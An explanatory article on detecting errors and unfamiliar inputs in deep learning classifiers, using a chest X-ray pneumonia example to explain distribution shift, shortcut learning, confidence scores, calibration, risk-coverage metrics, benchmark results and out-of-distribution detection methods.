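# Detecting failure and poor generalisation in deep learning, and explainable AI in human-AI teams

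## Why neural networks fail without warning

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a large mathematical function with numerical settings, called parameters, that a computer adjusts until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Deep networks analyse medical images, steer vehicles and write text. They also fail, meaning they produce outputs that are wrong for the task, and a wrong output usually has the same form as a right one.

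Two research fields deal with this problem. Failure detection develops methods that flag an output as probably wrong or an input as unlike the training data. Explainable AI develops methods that show a person why a model produced an output, and many of its proponents hold that people need such explanations to work well with AI. The easiest way to see why errors go unmarked is to look at a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories.

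### What a test set measures

Suppose a hospital wants a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its engineers collect X-rays that radiologists have labelled and split them at random into training, tuning and test sets. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley et al., 2018) describes this standard procedure. The engineers use the training set to adjust the network's parameters. The network computes a probability of pneumonia for each X-ray, and a loss function turns the gap between that probability and the label into a penalty. An algorithm then changes the parameters slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats this many thousands of times. The engineers use the tuning set to choose settings such as when to stop training, and they hold back the test set until the end. In this example, the test set contains 1,000 X-rays,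 and the classifier gets 920 of them right.

The hospital wants to know the true risk, which is the expected loss over all the films it will ever take. This is R = E[L(f(X), Y)], where X is a film, Y its correct label, f the classifier and L the loss. Nobody can compute R, so the engineers use the average loss over the films they have. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, state that with enough examples this average approaches the true risk, provided that the examples and the future cases come from the same distribution. If each misclassified film counts as a loss of 1, the measured risk is 0.08. The usual formula for sampling error, 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000), gives a margin of about 1.7 percentage points, so the hospital can expect between 90% and 94% accuracy on further films of its own. The 80 misclassifications are in-distribution errors,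 wrong outputs on inputs of the same kind as the training data.

If a second hospital with a different make of scanner installs the classifier, the margin of 1.7 points does not apply there, because the formula assumes that the tested films and the new ones come from the same source. Accuracy at the second hospital may be lower, equal or higher, and we cannot tell which from the 920 correct films.

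Studies of real hospitals have found all of these outcomes. Zech and colleagues trained pneumonia classifiers on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested them on held-out X-rays from the same places and on X-rays from elsewhere. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The classifier trained on both sources reached 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. In three of five such comparisons, performance was significantly worse on X-rays from elsewhere. The other two comparisons are weak evidence of safe transfer, since the Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases.

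A classifier can keep a high average AUC at a new hospital and still miss almost every case of one finding. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a network on NIH films and tested it on films from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Averaged over the findings that NIH shared with each new site, AUC fell from 0.857 on NIH films to 0.824 at Stanford, and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, where the labels were probably cleaner. A classifier also needs a threshold above which it reports a finding, and the thresholds set on NIH films transferred badly. For edema (fluid in the lungs), the share of true cases that the network reported fell from 0.424 on NIH films to 0.008 at Stanford, about one in 121, although the network still ranked edema films well above the others.

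### How the data can differ

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Statisticians classify shifts by which part of the relation between inputs X and labels Y has changed.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input does not. The second hospital's scanner is an example, because its films may be darker or sharper but a radiologist would read each one by the same criteria. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) also counts changes in imaging protocol and patient demographics as covariate shift.

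In label shift, the categories change in frequency, but the films within each category look the same as before. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Zech and colleagues' Mount Sinai films and in 1.2% of their NIH films. A difference this large matters even if the network is as good as before at recognising both diseased and healthy films. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 films at the first hospital show pneumonia, and the classifier finds 160 of them and correctly clears 760 of the other 800, for an accuracy of 92%. At a hospital where only 20 films in 1,000 show pneumonia, the same rates give 16 found and 931 correctly cleared. Accuracy rises to 94.7%, but 49 of the 65 films marked as pneumonia are now false alarms, compared with 40 of 200 before. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) advises recalibrating a model (readjusting its stated probabilities) whenever disease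 frequency changes.

Concept shift occurs when the correct label for the same film changes. Zech and colleagues' data contain something close to this. A Mount Sinai film was labelled positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The other two sources used a stricter rule, so two identical films could carry opposite labels.

These shifts are properties of a whole stream of cases, whereas an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a single case from outside the range or categories of the training data. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a classifier for dogs and cats that receives a picture of a fox. For the X-ray classifier, an OOD input could be a side view if the training set held only frontal views. Many papers use the term more broadly, for any shifted data.

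### No output for "none of these"

The fox exposes a limit in the arithmetic of most classifiers. The last layer of the network produces one raw number per category, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits z₁, …, zₖ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

The probabilities pᵢ are all positive and sum to one. An image with a logit of 4 for pneumonia and 1 for no pneumonia gets a pneumonia probability of 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7), or 0.95. An image with logits of −6 and −9 also gets 0.95, because the probability depends only on the difference between the logits, which is 3 in both cases. Adding the same constant to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Revisiting Unknowns* (2026) attributes overconfidence on outliers to this property, because it removes any sign that all the categories fit badly.

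A pneumonia classifier given a picture of a knee must therefore divide all of the probability between "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Even "no pneumonia" does not fit the knee, because in training it stood only for chests without pneumonia. Classifiers with a single yes-or-no output have the same limit, because their formula is equivalent to a softmax over two categories. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) concludes that rejecting an input requires a different training objective, either with an explicit reject option or without the rule that probabilities sum to one.

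An even split of 0.5 and 0.5 would serve as a warning, but only some odd inputs produce one. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) examines networks built from ReLUs, a very common unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each. As an input moves ever further from the training data in one direction, it eventually stays in a single region, where the gap between logits almost always grows in proportion to the distance. A gap of 3 means a probability of 0.95, a gap of 6 means 0.998, and larger gaps bring the probability closer to 1. Confidence therefore does not have to fall as inputs become less familiar. However, pixel values have a maximum, so no real image lies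 arbitrarily far away, and a network's confidence on strange images has to be measured by experiment.

### Shortcuts

A network trained to detect pneumonia can also fail on an ordinary chest film, because the rule it learned does not depend on signs of the disease. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. In one demonstration, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to use position, where a person would use shape, so it scored well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to guessing when the shapes changed places.

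A test set drawn from the same source cannot reveal which rule the network has learned, since both rules give the right answers on it. The training penalty does not favour shape over position either. A larger dataset does not necessarily help, because most of its photographs of cows will still show them on grass.

The pneumonia classifiers show the mechanism in practice. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital each film came from, and it was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films, partly because technicians place a metal token in the corner of the image and each hospital's token looks different. Because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai, ranking films by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia on the combined set. To test whether networks exploit such a difference, the team built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was distributed between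 the two hospitals. When the rates were equal, the classifier's AUC was 0.739 on held-out films and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, its AUC was 0.899 on held-out films and 0.641 on films from Indiana. The stronger shortcut raised the held-out score but lowered the Indiana score, so an engineer who had only the held-out score would have chosen the model that generalised worse.

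Shortcuts can cause a model to fail without warning because the misleading cue is really present in the image. An X-ray showing a token that the model associates with pneumonia can get a high pneumonia score even when the lungs are clear, and nothing unusual in the output reveals the error. Researchers sometimes find such cues by inspecting explanations of a model's outputs, which is how they found the token.

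The problem has persisted through several generations of models. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) still describes generalisation across hospitals as difficult for this reason. Retraining helps to a degree. *RoentMod* (2025) expanded a chest X-ray model's training data with synthetic films, each edited to show a single finding. This removed most of the shortcuts tested, but the model still reported pneumonia too often when a film contained an added lung mass, and it tended to miss findings that occurred alongside others.

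### The case for detectors, and an objection

A system that makes 10,000 decisions a day with 99.5% accuracy makes 50 errors a day, none of them marked. A reviewer rechecking cases at random would have to check 200 on average to find one. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) points out that confident outputs from deployed image classifiers are often accepted automatically, so a confident error is passed on to whatever depends on it.

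A detector reduces the number of cases people have to check, but a larger share of its alarms are false when errors are rarer. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested one on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. With the detector set to falsely flag 10% of successful runs, 25% of its alarms were real when 5% of runs failed, and only 6% were real when 1% failed. These figures imply that it caught about 63% of the failures. At the same rates, a detector would catch about 32 of the 50 errors in the 10,000 decisions and raise 995 false alarms. Reviewers would have about 1,030 cases to check instead of 10,000, but the detector would miss about 18 errors.

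In *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich gives a more general reason to build detectors. Air traffic control and nuclear plant crews assume their systems have failure modes nobody has yet observed, and treat every anomaly or near miss as a symptom of one. He proposes the same discipline for AI, which means looking for anomalies, explaining them, and leaving the final decision to the person with the most expertise.

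Improving a model's accuracy reduces its errors but does not always help it flag strange inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors on 56 versions of one image classifier, each trained with a different recipe. Detection improved with accuracy up to 76%, the level of the standard recipe, then declined slightly. The decline is so small (a rank correlation of −0.08) that it is safer to conclude only that detection stopped improving. The study kept the network's size fixed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that larger models and more training data do improve detection, though they do not remove its basic limits.

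The other answer to the developers is that people watching for a rare signal detect it less well the rarer it becomes and the longer they watch. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises this finding from human-factors research. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users supervising AI agents checked more closely after a visible failure, but the effect appeared short-lived. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent ran generic checks, which left them confident while they missed silent defects. However, *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that people depend on automation more as it becomes more reliable, but still less than its reliability warrants.

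Better models would still help. If accuracy rose to 99.95%, five errors a day would remain. Even if staff caught none of them, that is fewer than the 25 they miss when they catch half of 50. But higher accuracy doesn't remove the need for warnings, because the 99.95% is measured on a test set and no longer applies when the scanner changes, which is when staff most need a warning.

In a joint system of people and AI, a classifier would first label a film from the second hospital, say as pneumonia with probability 0.95. A detector then computes a confidence score, which is meant to be higher when the prediction is right, and may separately check whether the film resembles the training data. If both results are satisfactory, the system answers by itself; otherwise it abstains and defers the case to a radiologist. Kshirsagar's *Trustworthy AI for Safety-Critical Perception and Decision Systems*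 draws this arrangement as a loop with an explanation generator attached. The radiologist receives the film with the warning and perhaps an explanation, such as a heatmap of the regions that most influenced the output, though what a human partner needs to know is disputed. She then accepts or overrules the output. This protects the patient from a wrong output only if the detector flags the film and the radiologist heeds the warning, because she never sees a film that the detector passes.

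## Confidence scores for catching errors on familiar inputs

A detector for in-distribution errors compares the confidence score κ(x) of an input x with a threshold τ. The system answers if κ(x) is at least τ and abstains otherwise.

In the hospital example, the classifier gets 920 of 1,000 test films right. Engineers sort the films by confidence, let the classifier answer the 800 most confident ones and send the other 200 to a radiologist. The classifier gets 16 of the 800 wrong. Coverage, the share of cases the system answers itself, is 80%, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers, is 2%, compared with 8% if it answered every case. The other 64 errors are among the 200 films sent to the radiologist, so she finds a wrong output in about one film in three. In 200 films picked at random, she would expect 16 errors. She also has to read 136 films that the classifier had right,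 and nobody checks the 800 films it answered itself, including the 16 it got wrong.

How close a real system comes to these figures depends on the score. Some scores cost nothing to compute, while others require several networks.

### Softmax probability and entropy

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, κ(x) = max pᵢ, which is the probability that the classifier assigns to its chosen category. A film with 0.40 for pneumonia and 0.60 for no pneumonia scores 0.60. The classifier already computes these probabilities, so the score takes almost no extra computation. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline in 2016, and Shin and Kim still call it the canonical score.

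Entropy takes all of the probabilities into account:

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one category has all the probability and largest when every category has an equal share, so low entropy counts as high confidence. For the pneumonia classifier, entropy ranks the films in the same order as maximum probability, because with two categories both scores depend only on how far the pneumonia probability is from 0.5. With three or more categories, the orders can differ. For example, the probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same maximum, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95 (using natural logarithms).

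### Disagreement between networks

If engineers train the same network several times from different random starting parameters, they get somewhat different functions, known together as a deep ensemble. The system averages the probabilities of the M members into p̄ and can use the maximum or the entropy of that average as its score. It can also measure disagreement directly, with a quantity called mutual information:

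I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ)

Suppose five networks all give one chest X-ray a pneumonia probability of 0.60. For another X-ray, three of them give 0.98 and two give 0.03. Both averages are 0.60, so the maximum probability is the same, but the mutual information is 0 for the first X-ray and 0.56 for the second. Researchers usually read agreement on 0.60 as a sign that the X-ray itself is ambiguous, and a split as a sign that the training data were not enough to determine the answer.

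Five networks take five times as much computation to train and run as one. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) includes a comparison method that reduces this by using five copies of only the last layer. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's units at each training step. If engineers leave it on after training and run the same film several times, the outputs vary, and the system can treat them as an ensemble. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, used ten runs per image and saw no notable improvement from more. Training takes no more computation than usual, but every prediction takes ten times as much, and the method requires a network with dropout layers. Engineers can also run slightly altered copies of the film through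 the unmodified network, and Chapagai and colleagues tested a score of this kind on chest X-rays.

### Models that predict errors

Engineers can also train a second model to predict when the first will be wrong. ConfidNet, one of the methods that Bernhardt and colleagues tested, is a small network that takes the classifier's last internal layer as its input. It learns to predict the probability that the classifier gave to the correct category. If a healthy film gets 0.95 for pneumonia, the maximum softmax probability is 0.95, but ConfidNet's target is 0.05. The correct category is unknown once the system is in use, so ConfidNet has to estimate this probability from patterns it learned in training. It can learn little about errors if the classifier makes almost none on the training films.

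A classifier always gives an output to score, but an object detector, which draws boxes around the things it finds in an image, gives none for an object it misses. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor to recognise images in which the object detector YOLOv8 misses a person. They ran YOLOv8 on photographs with known positions of people and labelled a photograph unsafe if the detector missed anyone. A person counted as found if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was at least half of the area they covered together.

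The monitor combines YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network trained on unlabelled images. Two encoders turn the two sets of features into vectors of 64 numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between these vectors. The monitor is trained to make this angle small for safe images and large for unsafe ones. The team set a threshold at which the monitor wrongly flags 5% of the safe images in a validation set.

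YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in 2,693 test photographs, and 84.5% of the people in the photographs that the monitor accepted. The monitor does not change YOLOv8's output, so the whole gain comes from rejecting photographs in which YOLOv8 missed people. Zimmermann and colleagues do not report what share of photographs the monitor rejects, which would determine how often a vehicle had to slow down or call for help.

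The team's comparisons indicate that the gain comes mostly from using both sets of features. Three detectors of unfamiliar inputs reached only 65.1% to 65.5%, and a network trained on the same safety labels with DINO's features alone reached 69.1%. When the team kept both sets of features but replaced the cosine with an ordinary output layer, the network reached 83.7%, so the cosine itself contributes little. The team did not compare the monitor with YOLOv8's own confidence, the alternative that needs the least computation, so it is unknown whether the monitor beats it. The monitor also needs a second large network to process every image.

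### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score can be calibrated, meaning its values match how often the outputs are right, and it can separately be good at ranking right outputs above wrong ones. Only the ranking matters for deciding which 200 films the radiologist should read.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n predictions into bins by confidence, compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

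ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

*ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of risk control in image classification, uses 15 equal-width bins. If one bin contains 100 of the 1,000 films, with an average confidence of 0.95 and 90 correct answers, it adds 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 to the total.

Now suppose the classifier assigns a confidence of 0.92 to every film. All the films fall into one bin, where accuracy is also 0.92, so the ECE is zero and the calibration is perfect. But the score cannot help find the 80 errors, because it gives no reason to choose one set of 200 films over another.

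The standard measure of ranking is AUROC, which is AUC applied to errors. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as one half, so the constant score of 0.92 has an AUROC of 0.5. For the split into 800 and 200 films, suppose the system records only which group each film is in. The probability that a randomly chosen correct output is in the confident group and a randomly chosen error is in the other group is 784/920 × 64/80 = 0.682. Counting ties as one half adds 0.144, so the AUROC is 0.826.

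A badly calibrated score can also rank cases well, as Bernhardt and colleagues showed with a simulation of 10,000 cases. They drew each case's probability of being right, p, at random between 0 and 1. Model 1 reported p as its confidence, and Model 2 reported 0.9 + 0.1p, which is never below 0.9. Model 2's average confidence was about 0.95 although half of its answers were wrong, and its ECE was 0.45, against 0.02 for Model 1. Both models had an AUROC of 0.82 because they ranked the cases in the same order. Even a score equal to the true probability, like Model 1's, cannot completely separate errors from correct answers when many cases have a probability near 0.5.

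This limits how much recalibration can help detect errors. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides all the logits by a constant to make the probabilities less extreme. With two categories, this never changes how the films rank by confidence, only the threshold that produces a given split. With more categories, it can change the ranking of some films. Calibration matters more when a person reads the score as a probability, or when a hospital weighs it against the consequences of different mistakes.

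### The risk-coverage curve

AUROC covers all possible thresholds, but the hospital cannot use it to work out how many errors will remain. A risk-coverage curve shows this by plotting selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes. For the X-ray classifier, selective risk is 8% at full coverage and 2% at 80% coverage.

The area under this curve, AURC, summarises it in one number. To compute it, engineers sort the N cases from most to least confident, take the error rate Rₖ among the first k cases for every k, and average:

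AURC = (1/N) Σ Rₖ

Suppose a classifier's predictions for five films, ordered from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The error rates for the first one, two, three, four and five films are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, which average 0.197. If both errors came last, the average would be 0.13, so even a perfect ranking does not reach zero. For a classifier with 80 errors in 1,000 films, the AURC is about 0.0033 with a perfect ranking and 0.08 with a random one, and lower values are better. Researchers often multiply the AURC by 1,000, which gives 3.3 and 80 here.

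*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies these methods to identifying molecules, explains that AURC depends on both the model's overall error rate and the quality of the ranking. Researchers disagree about whether combining them is an advantage. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue for AURC because some methods change the classifier itself. A method that makes a classifier worse may add errors that are easy to flag, which raises its AUROC even though more outputs are wrong. Bernhardt and colleagues prefer AUROC because an ensemble is usually more accurate than a single network and can get a lower AURC without ranking its errors any better. AURC is more suitable when a hospital is choosing between complete systems, while researchers comparing several scores on the same classifier can use AUROC.

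### Two benchmarks from 2022

By 2022, researchers had proposed many confidence scores but had usually tested each on only a few datasets. Jaeger and colleagues compared about a dozen of them on six image datasets, using convolutional networks and vision transformers, a newer design, as classifiers. They tested familiar images and images with corruptions, new subtypes or new categories, and repeated most experiments five times. The following values are AURC × 1,000 for convolutional networks on familiar images.

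| Score | Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | Tissue slides (CAMELYON) | Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 62.3 | 10.1 | 70.2 | 5.62 |
| Entropy | 62.7 | 10.1 | 77.0 | 5.59 |
| Softmax averaged over 50 dropout runs | 52.6 | 6.93 | 67.0 | 5.23 |
| Mutual information over dropout runs | 53.5 | 7.40 | 76.9 | 5.71 |
| ConfidNet | 143 | 5.04 | 72.7 | 5.32 |

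ConfidNet halved the AURC (lower is better) of plain softmax on tissue slides but more than doubled it on wildlife photographs. Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no method from the literature beat the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. However, they also counted the average over dropout runs as a softmax baseline, and it beat the single run in all four columns but took 50 times the computation. But with the vision transformer on shifted tissue slides, the dropout average had an AURC of 304, compared with 62.5 for a single run.

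The study also tested whether different measures of disagreement detect different problems. In theory, mutual information should work best on new categories, and the average entropy of the individual runs on familiar but ambiguous images. The average entropy was generally better on familiar images, but mutual information was not better on shifted ones.

Some earlier comparisons may have understated the performance of the softmax baseline because of a rounding error. Computers usually store softmax probabilities with 32 bits. At that precision, logit gaps of 18 and 30 both give a probability of exactly 1, so two images with these gaps get the same confidence score. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, moving from 32 to 64 bits raised the softmax AUROC from 0.859 to 0.949.

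Bernhardt and colleagues asked the same question about medical images, testing nine scores on six datasets, which included 26,684 chest X-rays labelled for pneumonia, photographs of the retina and ultrasound scans of the breast. To isolate the effect of the score, they used the same architecture for every method and trained all the networks with dropout, even where the score did not use it. No score consistently beat softmax. They found the same when they repeated the methods that needed less computation with two other architectures.

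On the pneumonia data, an ensemble of three networks classified the films slightly better than one network (AUC 0.877 versus 0.871), but across the six datasets, ensembles' confidence scores were not consistently better at identifying errors. TrustScore, which compares a film's distance to training examples of the predicted category with its distance to examples of other categories, did well on some datasets but clearly worse than softmax on pneumonia. The team found that the network's internal features separated the categories less cleanly in the pneumonia data.

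Softmax confidence was far from reliable in absolute terms. Its AUROC for detecting errors was above 0.75 on every dataset, but at a false-alarm rate of 20% it still missed a very high share of errors on most of them. The invented X-ray classifier, which misses 20% of its errors at a false-alarm rate of 15%, is therefore probably a favourable case. Both benchmarks used networks that are fairly small by current standards. Larger ensembles may still help, because Bernhardt and colleagues tried ensembles of only three members and Jaeger and colleagues' main comparison included no separately trained ensembles.

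### What work since 2025 adds

Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, look for signs of error in the layers before the output. Their method, MACS, compresses the inputs to each selected layer and clusters similar patterns. It counts how often training images of each category fall into each cluster, which gives each layer its own estimate of the category probabilities. For a given image, the estimates from all the selected layers form a map. The confidence score is the similarity between this map and the typical map for the predicted category, which MACS builds from training images that the classifier labelled correctly and with high confidence.

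Capelli and colleagues compared MACS with softmax on CIFAR-100, and softmax was better at ranking errors. Its AUROC was 0.87 on a convolutional network and 0.90 on a vision transformer, against 0.83 and 0.87 for MACS. MACS did slightly better at a threshold that accepts 95% of the correct predictions, where 63% of the errors passed on the convolutional network and 55% on the transformer, against 65% and 57% for softmax. The researchers consider this second measure more relevant in practice, but the two-point difference is small compared with the share of errors that both scores missed, which was more than half.

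Changing how the classifier learns has produced a clearer gain. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, worked with networks that recognise human actions from video and optical flow, a record of how each part of the picture moves. Each source has its own branch with its own prediction, and a further layer combines the two. The researchers noticed that when the combined prediction was wrong, its confidence was often lower than that of at least one branch. If c is the combined confidence and c₁ and c₂ are those of the branches, their method adds this penalty during training:

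L = ½ [max(0, c₁ − c) + max(0, c₂ − c)]

When the combined prediction is right, raising its confidence reduces both this penalty and the ordinary training loss. When the combined prediction is wrong, the ordinary loss keeps its confidence low, so the easiest way to reduce the penalty is to make the overconfident branch less confident. The method also creates artificial failures by swapping some internal features between the two branches, and trains the network to be less confident on them.

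Liu and colleagues did test against softmax. On HMDB51, a set of short film and YouTube clips, AUROC rose from 0.883 to 0.920 and AURC × 1,000 fell from 29.6 to 20.0. Both measures also improved on the other three video datasets, although AURC × 1,000 on a set of kitchen recordings fell only from 115.0 to 103.3. Accuracy on HMDB51 rose by one percentage point, which explains part of the lower AURC but not the higher AUROC, although the retrained network makes a somewhat different set of errors. In their supplement, they report that the penalty alone lowered average confidence in wrong answers from 0.80 to 0.63 and left confidence in right answers almost unchanged, at 0.95 and 0.96.

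This method still uses the maximum softmax probability as its score, but the training makes that score more informative. Computing it takes only one run of the network. However, the method requires retraining, so a hospital that buys a finished classifier cannot use it. The published tests also all involve networks that combine at least two sources of data.

### Confident errors

A confidence score computed from a model can be wrong for the same reason the model is. Suppose the hospital's classifier relies on a metal token like those in Zech and colleagues' films, and gives a healthy patient's film a pneumonia probability of 0.97. Maximum probability and entropy both rank this prediction among the most confident. The members of an ensemble were trained on the same films and probably all use the token, so they agree. A second model trained to predict errors has mostly seen films on which the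 token led to the right answer, so it is likely to give a high score too, and the film ends up in the group of 800.

In Capelli and colleagues' experiments with adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to make the classifier fail, softmax confidence detected errors well only when the classifier made them with low confidence. Two of the four attacks leave the wrong category only just ahead of the right one, and softmax detected these images with AUROCs between 0.93 and 0.96. The other two push the classifier towards a confident wrong answer, and there softmax was close to chance, at 0.50 to 0.56. MACS still reached 0.78 to 0.87 on these, so the earlier layers contained evidence that was missing from the output. Films with a misleading token may be harder for MACS than these attacks, because its typical map for pneumonia would come from training films that often show the same token.

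Zimmermann and colleagues' pedestrian monitor includes DINO because a second network with different training can supply information that the first one lacks. But the monitor learned about failures only from ordinary photographs. On six sets of unusual images, such as sketches, paintings and scenes in bad weather, YOLOv8 found an average of 29.1% of the people without the monitor and 34.2% in the images that the monitor accepted. The paper's results do not support the 85% that its conclusion gives for unfamiliar images as well. Two simpler methods, which measure how far an image is from the training data, did better than the monitor on sketches.

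## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how well an input fits the training data, regardless of the label the classifier gives it. If the X-ray classifier receives a picture of a knee and returns "pneumonia" with probability 0.97, the answer passes a confidence threshold. An OOD detector is meant to flag the picture because nothing like it was in the training set. Engineers can set the detector's threshold using only familiar films, for example so that 95% of them pass. They usually have no sample of the unfamiliar films the detector will receive.

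The maximum softmax probability can also serve as an out-of-distribution (OOD) score. Other scores use information that softmax discards, either the overall level of the logits or the network's internal features.

### The energy score

The energy score depends on the overall level of the logits, which cancels out in softmax:

E(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

Suppose a classifier with three categories produces the logits 10, 2 and 1 for one image and 3, −5 and −6 for another. Each logit of the second image is 7 lower, so both images get a top softmax probability of about 0.9995. The exponentials add up to about 22,037 for the first image and 20.1 for the second, which gives energies of about −10 and −3. Familiar images tend to have a large logit for their own category and therefore low energy. A detector with a threshold of −6 would accept the first image and flag the second.

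Computing the energy score requires no retraining and no second run of the network. However, the ordinary training loss uses only the softmax probabilities, so low energy on familiar images is a by-product of training that the loss does not guarantee.

### Distances between features

Before computing its logits, a network turns each image into a list of numbers called features, often several hundred. Images that the network treats alike have similar features, so a detector can measure how far a new image's features are from those of the training images.

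The Mahalanobis method summarises the training images by category. Engineers run them all through the network, compute the average feature vector μ_c of each category c, and compute a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and which of them vary together. If e(x) is the feature vector of a new image, its score is

s(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

The detector computes the distance to every category average and keeps the smallest. The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to deviations in directions where familiar images vary a lot. For example, suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An image that differs from the nearest average by 2 in only the first feature has a squared distance of (2/2)² = 1, while an image that differs by 2 in only the second has (2/0.5)² = 16. The second image is much more unusual, although both are equally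 far from the average in ordinary distance.

This method assumes that each category forms a single cluster around its average. A nearest-neighbour detector does not make that assumption. It stores the features of the training images and scores a new image by the distance from its features to the k-th closest stored ones. If the healthy films form two separate clusters, say from two scanners, a film in either cluster is close to its neighbours even though the average of all healthy films may lie in the empty space between the clusters. The detector has to keep the stored features and search them for every new film.

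Both methods have versions that use several layers. Capelli and colleagues describe one that counts how many neighbours in each layer agree with the classifier's prediction. Another computes a Mahalanobis distance at each layer and trains a small model on examples of unfamiliar inputs to weight the layers. When those examples come from the test dataset, Capelli and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound, because a deployed system would not have them.

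### Training with sample outliers

Outlier exposure uses unfamiliar examples to train the classifier itself. Engineers collect a set of outliers, such as films of knees and hands, and train the network to spread its probability evenly over the categories when it receives one:

L = E_in[CE(f(x), y)] + α E_out[CE(f(x′), u)]

CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The first term is the ordinary loss on familiar images x with labels y. The second term, weighted by α, applies to outliers x′, and its target u gives every category an equal probability. With two categories, a knee film given a 0.97 probability of pneumonia has a cross-entropy of 1.77, compared with a minimum of 0.69 for an even split. After training, low softmax confidence can indicate an unfamiliar input.

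Outlier exposure can make the classifier worse at its main task. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compares two networks trained on CIFAR-10, one of them with outlier exposure. The outliers improved detection of most new categories, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. They also lowered accuracy on familiar images, and by more than 10% on images of familiar categories whose appearance had changed. Chest X-rays from a second hospital's scanner can differ in appearance in this way, so a hospital's classifier could become better at detecting knee X-rays but less accurate on those chest X-rays.

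Engineers can instead add a category for "anything else". The same researchers trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra category. The network recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar because they resemble cups, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the familiar categories. The extra category works if engineers can predict which kinds of unfamiliar input will arrive.

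### Near and far inputs

Researchers call an unfamiliar input near OOD if it resembles the training categories and far OOD if it is clearly different. For the X-ray classifier, a chest X-ray showing a disease absent from the training set would be near OOD, and a photograph of a dog would be far OOD. The boundary is a matter of judgement, so benchmarks label whole datasets as near or far.

OpenOOD is a widely used benchmark for detecting inputs unlike the training data. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, its near sets are CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, two other collections of small photographs. Its far sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Its creators removed images that overlap with the training categories, including 2,502 from the near sets.

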